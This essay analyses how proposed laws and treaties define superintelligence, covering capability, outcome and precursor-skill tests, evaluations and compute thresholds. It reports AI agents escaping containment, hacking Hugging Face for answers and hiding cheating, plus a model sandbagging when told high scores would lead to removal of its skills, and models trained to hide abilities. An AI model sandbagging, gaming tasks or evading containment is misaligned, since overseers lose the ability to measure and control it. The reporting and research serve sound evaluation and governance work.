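An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines superintelligence but does not prohibit it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025 to have the Department of Energy test advanced models and advise Congress about them. Under the bill, a superintelligence has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", it can match or exceed people across "most domains or tasks", and it can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

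Some of this wording is loose, especially the combination of "potentially" and "could plausibly", but that does little harm because nobody's duties depend on the definition of superintelligence. It only describes what officials should look out for. A separate test, based on the computation used in training, determines which developers must submit to evaluation and risk fines of at least $1 million a day.

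Sanders and Casar used very similar wording in a criminal ban. Their summary of 3 September 2026 defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Unlike the earlier wording, this definition did not require autonomy or self-modification, and it replaced "most" with "a broad range".

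That describes human-level AI. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that equals people across most tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Another American bill, reproduced by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, defines AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", a slightly higher bar than Sanders and Casar set for superintelligence. A machine equal to people at everything may be superhuman in practice, since it would work faster and its owner could run thousands of copies. But that is an argument for banning human-level AI, a much larger request to make of Congress.

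S. 5493, the bill introduced on 23 September, sets a higher bar, under which matching human ability is no longer enough. The first of its two definitions covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also reports that the system must exceed human ability.

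Whether the frontier models of late 2026 already qualify depends on which people a court compares them with. They far outperform the average adult on most written tasks, including translation, programming and professional exams. To compare them with professionals, a court could use GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work from 44 occupations. In this test, experienced people in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that they had rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the professional's in 71% of comparisons, and newer models are stronger. On that evidence, AI had met the wording of the 3 September summary about nine months before Sanders and Casar published it.

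The 23 September wording is harder to apply, and draws no longer count. GDPval consists of well-specified pieces of work and leaves out tasks like running a project for a year or managing a difficult colleague. There is no agreed list of cognitive tasks, so nobody can determine whether a model wins at most of them. A prosecutor would pick tests with clear right answers, and the defence would pick jobs that models still do badly. Companies would also have a reason to stop publishing comparisons in which their models beat professionals, since prosecutors could use them as evidence.

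Comparison with humans is also a proxy for the bill's target, which the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders described as "machines humans cannot control". Control depends on how a system behaves and how well its owners contain it, as well as on its ability. A model that is mediocre at most tasks but very good at hacking and persuasion could be more dangerous than one with better general ability. The bill's second definition addresses that case.

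### Power to cause an outcome

Under this second definition, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", according to the September summary, which gives the overthrow or undermining of the American government as an example. The introduced version adds the destruction of humanity, according to Cappelletti. The MIRI draft treaty similarly defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. These definitions describe the danger directly, so they do not require anyone to count tasks or choose a representative human. No AI publicly available in late 2026 has shown abilities close to those they describe.

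Clause 3 of ControlAI's bill is a British version on a smaller scale. It covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An "AI system" is anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. The clause does not compare the system with humans or require it to be general.

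The bill's wording fits a swarm of armed drones that uses machine learning to find and destroy air defences. Any swarm worth buying can neutralise armed forces, and in the wrong hands it could seriously damage British security. Because the bill binds the Crown, the Ministry of Defence could not commission one on this reading. A judge would probably resist the reading, because clause 1 gives the Act's purpose as preventing superintelligence, but a defence contractor's lawyer would still have to advise on it.

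The drafters could have excluded the swarm by requiring the system to act on its own. The bill defines independent action for its list of skills, but clause 3 does not use the concept. A speech supporting the bill, which Pinsent Masons quoted, described superintelligence as a rogue power "under no one's command". Clause 3 does not include that condition, so it also covers a powerful weapon under someone's command.

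The larger weakness of any outcome test is proof, because nobody can safely find out by experiment whether a system could overthrow a government. A prosecutor would have to show that the system can do various smaller things and ask the jury to infer that together they give it the forbidden power, which comes close to the guesswork that *Johnson* condemned. In practice the trial would be about these component skills, which both bills also list directly.

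### Lists of named skills

Clause 5 of the British bill would require the Home Secretary to specify four "precursor skills". They are gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, obtaining enough money or credit to buy infrastructure or hire staff, and developing or procuring dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The AI must have the skill "independently", meaning that any human involvement is nominal, or limited to things like supplying resources and carrying out the AI's instructions. An evaluator could design a test for each skill, which is an improvement on clause 3.

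The list does not set levels of proficiency, however. A skill qualifies if greater proficiency in it is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity to an ASI system". Under clause 7, activities "designed to produce a material improvement" in a listed skill count as facilitating the development of superintelligence, which is an offence.

Read literally, this covers a company that trains an AI to test its clients' networks, and it may cover a hedge fund, though neither is on a path to superintelligence in any ordinary sense. The clients consent to the testing, but an AI that can break in with permission can also break in without it, and the company's business is making the AI better at breaking in. A hedge fund's trading system that runs without human decisions obtains financial assets independently, and a successful one obtains enough to rent servers and pay staff.

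Prohibited capabilities also overlap with ordinary programming. Learning to write software teaches a model how software fails, so hacking ability tends to rise with coding ability even when the developer doesn't want it to. To address this, Clause 13 would require developers to manage abilities that are not on the list but are liable to produce "transferable gains" in one that is. For a coding assistant, that could include the programming ability customers pay for.

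The American bill, by contrast, would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system, even inside their own company, if it displays a single "superintelligence precursor characteristic." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill gives six examples, including hacking and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call also lists the capacities to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

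Current models have several of these capabilities. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Sanders also cited an incident, described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide that they were cheating.

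Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its reading of the list seems correct. The sponsors might not mind, since they want frontier development to stop for now, but they presented that halt as temporary. If the ban on precursor characteristics is permanent, like the ban on superintelligence itself, the list would stop the same companies much earlier, so raising the threshold for superintelligence between 3 and 23 September made little practical difference.

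The September summary suggests one solution, since it has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer could in principle remove a model's hacking ability and keep the rest. Current methods do this badly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested methods for making models forget facts, then briefly retrained the models on related facts they had been allowed to keep. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the supposedly forgotten facts. Much of the knowledge was still in the weights, and unlearning had only made it harder to access.

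### A protein predictor and a general model

AlphaFold 2, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Laboratories used to need months or years to work out a single shape. AlphaFold 2 is far better at this than any unaided human, but definitions that compare AI with human ability don't cover it, because one task is neither "most" nor "a broad range". The outcome tests don't cover it either. The British list also excludes it, because people decide what to do with its predictions.

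AlphaFold is less clearly legal under the American list. Researchers led by Microsoft showed in *Science* in 2025 that protein-design software can rewrite known toxins so that the screening programs of DNA suppliers miss many of them. They used predicted structures to judge which rewritten toxins would probably still work. The bill's word "uplift" normally means the help a tool gives someone beyond what they could manage without it, and a structure predictor gives some. Coverage of the bill in Reason and Roll Call mentions no minimum amount. Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but a biologist could reasonably ask whether the bill permits the software most likely to produce them. If "uplift" meant a substantial increase in a novice's chance of making a weapon, AlphaFold would almost certainly be legal.

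A general model raises a different difficulty, because its abilities depend on what someone connects it to. On its own, a language model turns text into more text. With a command line, a web browser, a file for notes and a program that keeps prompting it to continue, the same model, its weights unchanged, becomes an agent that can work for hours. John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues measured the effect in *SWE-agent* (2024), using real bug reports from open-source software. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of the bugs when it received relevant files, and 12.5% when it could search, edit and run the code itself. The ninefold gain came entirely from the tools, though both percentages are very low by current standards.

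A definition that covered only the finished product would be easy to evade. A company could train the model, leave the tools to a subsidiary, and truthfully state that neither product alone was superintelligent. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" closes this loophole, and Hawley and Blumenthal also included what the AI "can enable a device or software" to do. Both wordings make a model's legal status depend on tools that other people may invent later. A lawful model could become unlawful because a student published a better program for running it, and a ban on possession would then apply to everyone who had a copy.

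### How easy is "easily"?

American gun law has used a similar phrase for decades. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and a related statute covers guns that can readily be restored to automatic fire. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a machine gun was readily restorable even though restoring it would take a full day in a properly equipped machine shop. In 2022 the regulator listed factors for deciding what counts as "readily", including time, expertise, equipment and expense.

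The Supreme Court upheld that regulation on its face in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a case about kits for assembling untraceable guns. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on a popular kit that someone with no experience of it had assembled into a working gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The Court did not decide harder cases, such as kits that need much more work.

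A statute on AI could list the same factors, for example a maximum cost and number of working hours for a competent engineer. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and found that most cost less than 1% of the original training run. Many of them improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A limit of 1% of the training cost would therefore include many techniques that substantially improve a model.

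The comparison with guns fails when it comes to proof. A firearms examiner can show that a kit is easily made into a gun by assembling and firing it, but an examiner would have to build a superintelligence to show that a model is easily modified into one. The phrase "easily modified" is therefore workable for listed skills, which an examiner can safely bring out in a laboratory, but close to useless for superintelligence itself.

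### Proving a capability in court

Developers and governments measure a model's abilities with evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks. To test hacking, for example, an evaluator puts an agent in a sealed network with planted flaws and records how far it gets. The score depends on elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance through better instructions and tools, further training or more attempts. Success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt or under different conditions.

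This asymmetry suits a criminal trial fairly well, because the prosecutor needs to show only one success. A recording of an agent breaking into a realistic network is good evidence that it can hack. The defence could argue that the model had seen the solution during training, or that real networks have defenders who would have noticed. None of the bills addresses how often an agent must succeed. An agent that succeeds once in two hundred attempts "can" break in, and for someone who can afford two hundred attempts, it differs from a reliable agent mainly in cost.

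It is harder to show that a model lacks a prohibited capability than to show that it has one. If a developer's tests don't find the capability, the model may be weak or the developer may not have tried very hard to find it, and a ban would reward companies for not trying. Companies may also cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did when it fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. American regulators exposed the deception in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust on real roads.

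An AI model can also underperform without anyone at the company intending it. Apollo Research (2024), a British safety group, gave several models an arithmetic test along with a document stating that a high score would lead the developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, normally got nearly every question right, but its score dropped to about a third. Retraining can counter this. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Retraining on a few good demonstrations of the task often restored the ability without the password. Evaluators therefore need permission to retrain a model as well as to ask it questions.

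Clause 25 of the British bill lets inspectors "operate, test and interact with" a developer's AI and demand technical assistance, but does not mention retraining. Inspectors may also exclude the company's staff from the test and forbid the company to keep the questions, which stops it from preparing the model for the next inspection. The government may publish only broad conclusions. This secrecy is sensible for routine monitoring but awkward for a prosecution, since English criminal courts do not convict on evidence that the defence has not seen. Prosecutors would have to disclose the test, which would let developers prepare models for it, or rebuild the case with a different test.

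Clause 13(2) contains the central legal test for a precursor skill. An improvement is "material" if someone with relevant expertise in evaluation would, on the evidence reasonably available at the time, consider it "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity". Courts are used to tests based on a hypothetical expert. Patent judges have long asked what would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field, and they decide this by hearing real experts on both sides.

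But "meaningful" adds little to "material", and the clause leaves open what the expert should compare the model with. If the baseline is the same model earlier in its training, every general-purpose model makes a meaningful gain in hacking as it learns to program, because it starts with no hacking ability. If it is the best model already on sale, a company can copy a competitor's dangerous abilities without making a meaningful gain. The Home Secretary may prescribe thresholds, but under clause 13(3) these would be evidence rather than conclusive proof, so a company that stayed below one could still face prosecution.

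Clause 13(2) defines "material" only "for the purposes of this section", which deals with safety precautions and punishes breaches with fines. Clause 7, which creates the offence carrying a life sentence, uses the same term without defining it. A court would probably apply the clause 13 definition, but someone facing life imprisonment should not have to rely on that.

### Finding out too late

Critics of capability-based definitions have an objection that applies to all three kinds:

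1. A criminal law should let people know, before they act, whether the act is forbidden.
2. Under a capability-based definition, the answer depends on what the finished system can do.
3. A developer cannot know what the system can do until it has trained and tested it.
4. The ban therefore either punishes people for something they could not have known, or has no effect until the system exists.

For most products, a law that takes effect only on completion would be tolerable, because the authorities could seize and destroy the product. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that nobody could seize or shut down the finished system, so they would consider such a law a failure.

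Developers can predict some of a model's capabilities before training it by training smaller versions and extrapolating. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI showed that it had accurately predicted the model's final error at guessing the next word, using models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted the score on a test of short programming problems, but acknowledged that some abilities were hard to predict. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) had collected many cases where a skill, such as adding long numbers, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave credit for each correct digit, progress was smooth.

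Smooth capability curves help forecasters more than courts, because legal tests are all-or-nothing. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in has not gained access. A developer can see from the curve that its models are getting closer to completing the tenth step, but not whether the next training run will be enough. Nobody knows which score on any test corresponds to the ability to overthrow a government, so even a perfect forecast of scores would leave it uncertain whether a model meets the outcome definitions.

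A developer can also pause during training to test the unfinished model. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to testing at every fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that also counts improvements in method. Tests have to be frequent enough that a model cannot go from clearly safe to clearly dangerous between them, and developers need further tests to catch abilities that come from later fine-tuning and tools. Testing in stages works much better if the prohibited level of capability is well below the dangerous one, because a late discovery is then not a disaster. This is the best argument for banning precursor skills, though such a ban would also rule out AI for penetration testing, hedge funds and perhaps coding.

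Under a recklessness standard, a court would ask whether the developer took an unjustified risk given what it knew at the time, much as it would judge a dangerous driver who happened to hit nobody. The developer would not need to know the result beforehand, but it would need some evidence of how large the risk was, so these cases would also depend on forecasts and staged tests.

### The companies' own thresholds

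Since 2023, the largest developers have set their own capability thresholds, which provide useful evidence of how such definitions work. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models as "High" or "Critical" in several areas. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. This threshold is more precise than any in the bills, though "many" and "well-defended" are still open to interpretation.

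According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. Bilge, who writes for ControlAI, took the announcement as a sign that nobody is ready for superintelligent AI. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether a model has Critical capabilities.

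"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a company deciding how careful to be. Anthropic used it in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model without having determined that the model needed them. In a criminal court, however, the prosecutor must prove the capability beyond reasonable doubt. The gap between these standards is wide, and the OpenAI model was somewhere in it. A ban that required such proof would have allowed OpenAI to carry on, but one that required only "cannot rule out" would convict people because a test had been inconclusive.

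Tests also become less useful as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its automated tests for the ability to do AI research. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, the company relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought that it could. This was probably the best evidence available, because the respondents knew both the model and the work well. But it would be weak evidence in a trial of Anthropic, because all 16 worked for the company.

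The clearest dispute over a threshold arose in the same month, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that law, because at the High level OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself and the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Both sides agreed on how capable the model was at hacking but disagreed about what the framework required at that level.

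## Defining by training compute

A compute-based definition limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers have to decide that number in advance to reserve the chips, so they can know whether a run is legal before they start it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the MIRI draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would rather limit what a system can do. They chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

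Training compute is a proxy for how dangerous a model is, much as blade length is in laws that limit pocketknives to three inches. Compute is harder to measure than a blade, and the danger of a model trained with a given amount of it changes from year to year.

### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on numbers with a decimal point. The totals for large models are around 10²⁵, or ten trillion trillion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the figure. One starts from the hardware:

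C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. A company that runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, at a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, uses just over 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method needs only the size of the model and the amount of data:

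C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

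One of the Commission's examples suggests that the two methods can differ widely, although they should agree. Its "Model H" has one billion parameters and took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train, which is 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the hardware formula. The Commission does not name the model, but the details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The other formula gives 6.6 × 10²² FLOP for those numbers, a tenth as much. The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, so whether this model qualifies depends on the formula used. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, but lets companies pick either method.

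### Sixteen chips for a week

The MIRI draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without putting them in a monitored facility. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Each H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶ and would take at least 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP.

This assumes that every chip works at full speed all week, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Meta reported reaching about 40% of peak 16-bit speed when training its largest Llama 3 model. At that rate the same run takes 18 days.

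Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days, but they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The treaty, like the Commission, counts an 8-bit operation in full, although it is less precise.

| 16 H100s, assuming | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training of existing models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on new models) |
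|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 100% utilisation | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |

The treaty's weak point is its limit on further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues reasonably argue that few people would wait two years to train a forbidden model on hidden chips. But someone who starts from an existing model could exceed that limit in ten weeks to six months.

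Utilisation matters just as much in a large run. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula with the utilisation rates that the developers measured at each stage. The two main stages reached 85% and 56%, and the larger model's total came to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming 30% throughout would have given less than half that total. The gap between 85% and Meta's 40% may partly reflect different measurements. Monitoring software for Nvidia chips usually reports the share of time a chip was busy, which can be far higher than the share of peak speed it achieved. The Commission's formula requires the share of peak speed, but the guidelines only call it "GPU utilisation".

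A legislator could avoid this dispute by assuming 100% utilisation and counting the most compute the chips could have performed. That would overstate the compute used in every run, so the limit would have to be higher. But the prosecutor would need only the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours, which data centres already record.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate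 a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The guidelines add the lower figure of 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, or that make images or video from text. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, records that the consultation draft had suggested 10²². The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not mean to regulate. The figure is only an indication, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to forecast the weather or play chess does not count as general-purpose.

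California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text on Counsel Stack. Including integer operations covers training done on whole numbers, which does not count as FLOP in the strict sense. A developer is covered once it starts a training run intended to use that much compute. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with the same compute threshold, partly because he thought focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

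New York's RAISE Act also triggers duties at 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required that the computation cost more than $100 million as well. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its output, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

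None of these laws prohibits training a model, but the Sanders–Casar bill would, at least temporarily. Sanders and Casar's short summary gives no figure, but Stan reports from the longer one that the pause covers systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU requires companies above the same threshold to write reports, while the bill would require American companies to stop. After the pause, companies would submit plans to the new department before developing a model, according to Roll Call. It is less clear what a company could do during the pause with a model it had already trained, since retraining a chatbot to stop it from helping with cyberattacks is also work on an advanced system.

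The MIRI draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must give written approval, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which give figures. Their bans begin at 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so supporters of a treaty differ by up to a factor of a thousand on where a ban should begin.

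ControlAI's UK superintelligence bill sets no numerical compute threshold. Clause 4 would require the Secretary of State to list "compute", defined as the capacity of chips designed or configured mainly for AI, as a precursor resource. Designated suppliers would have to record who uses their capacity, how much, and for what purpose if they know it. They would also have to tell the government about any customer who takes more than a prescribed share of their total capacity. That share is a poor guide to danger, because a tenth of Amazon's capacity is far more than all of a small company's. Clause 7 does not include using a large amount of compute among the activities that count as facilitating superintelligence. Police could therefore use compute records as a source of information, but would need other evidence to prove the offence.

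| Rule | Figure | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties | In force |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, for certain types of output | Indication that a model is general-purpose, with lighter duties | In use |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Duties | Law, from January 2027 |
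| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ operations | Pause | Bill |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for existing models) | Prohibition | Draft |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Draft |
| UK bill, clause 4 | None | Reporting by chip suppliers | Bill |

### Limits on chips and buildings

A law can also cap a facility's computing speed, which makes a forbidden training run take longer and gives inspectors more time to find it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Andrea Miotti's treaty proposal limits each cluster to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), and Anthony Aguirre's limits each to 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes almost four months.

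Scher and colleagues set their limit far lower, at 16 H100s, because they expect few hobbyists to own that many. They define a cluster by its total speed or memory, and treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. They write that a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, but that one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

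The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would set a cruder limit by stopping the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it for AI "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it draws more than 20 megawatts and either uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

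An inspector could check the power and cooling in an afternoon. But Frontier, a supercomputer that the US Department of Energy uses for scientific research, draws more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so it meets those criteria too. A site just under 20 megawatts would fall below the power threshold but could still be used for large AI training runs. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100 for the whole facility, it could hold roughly 14,000 chips, which would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three weeks at 40% utilisation. Its owner could still come under the "at scale" test, but that wording is much vaguer. The moratorium also would not stop training in existing data centres, and it would end only when Congress had passed laws on AI safety and on other matters such as electricity bills and union jobs.

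### What belongs in the count

A developer can train one model in dozens of stages, discard the results of some, and use other models to help. A compute threshold is enforceable only if the law specifies which of this work counts toward it. The European Commission has addressed this question in more detail than anyone else, and its general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

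Failed experiments don't count under the guidelines, and neither does research that only teaches the staff how to train more efficiently. This makes sense as a measure of the finished model, but it leaves out a lot of computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of released models. The treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, so a run above 10²⁴ FLOP is a violation even if the model turns out useless. A criminal ban should probably cover failed runs too, because a developer who crosses the limit and deletes a disappointing model has taken the same risk as one who succeeds.

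The Commission counts the computation used to make synthetic data, meaning training data generated by another model. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It does not have to count the computation for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody can reliably distinguish that data from the rest of the internet. A company near the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data before training on it.

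In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to favor what scored well. Much of the computation goes into the attempts. The Commission's general rule counts that computation because it contributes to the model's capabilities, but excludes the training of a separate model that does the scoring. California includes later reinforcement learning in its total. The treaty lists reinforcement learning as a kind of training run but leaves unclear whether the attempts count, since they don't change any parameters until the algorithm uses them.

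Distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, is the largest gap in the European Commission's count of training compute. The Commission includes the computation used to generate those answers, if they are private, but not the computation used to train the stronger model. Under a ban, this would matter a great deal for powerful models that already exist when the ban begins, but less for new ones, because training a stronger model above the limit would itself be a crime.

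A developer might also train several models below the limit and combine their weights. The Commission adds up the training computation of every model in the merger, so two models of 6 × 10²⁴ would count as one of 1.2 × 10²⁵. US law has long addressed a similar tactic in banking, where banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and splitting a payment to avoid the report is a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had split payments to a casino, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew this was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove this knowledge within the year. An AI statute with a numerical limit would need a similar clause on splitting.

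The most difficult case is a developer who modifies someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this developer becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the developer cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach this level. The rule was meant to spare small businesses the paperwork, and it does that well.

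The one-third limit would be far too generous in a ban. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training an earlier model, V3, which had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. According to DeepSeek, the extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% as much. R1 attracted wide attention in January 2025 because it rivalled OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. If a different company had done the extra training, it would have been well under the one-third limit. At 40% utilisation, the extra training comes to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the treaty's limit for existing models, so the treaty would have prohibited it.

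The EU rule also allows several companies in succession to add 30% each without any of them becoming responsible. California's definition appears to have the same gap, because it applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, the full 10²⁶ operations.

Enforcing a compute threshold depends on honest records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it compared, including the EU and the United States, rely on figures reported by companies and have no independent technical way to check them. A prosecutor could usually show that a large run took place by obtaining invoices, power bills and server logs. It would be harder to prove that a run used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over a threshold of 10²⁵, because the choice of estimation method alone can change the total tenfold. In a criminal trial, the threshold would be clear only for runs well above it.

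### How the figure ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continues, it will fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. Training that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take 10²², which 16 H100s could perform in a week or two. Given the uncertainty in Ho's estimate, this could take anywhere from three to eight years. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering its thresholds to hold the permitted capability steady, which is why the treaty also restricts research on better methods.

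Training compute is rising, so more models pass any fixed threshold over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023, only a handful of models had passed it, including GPT-4. Epoch AI counted more than 30 by June 2025. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ in mid-2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would pass 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would pass 10²⁶.

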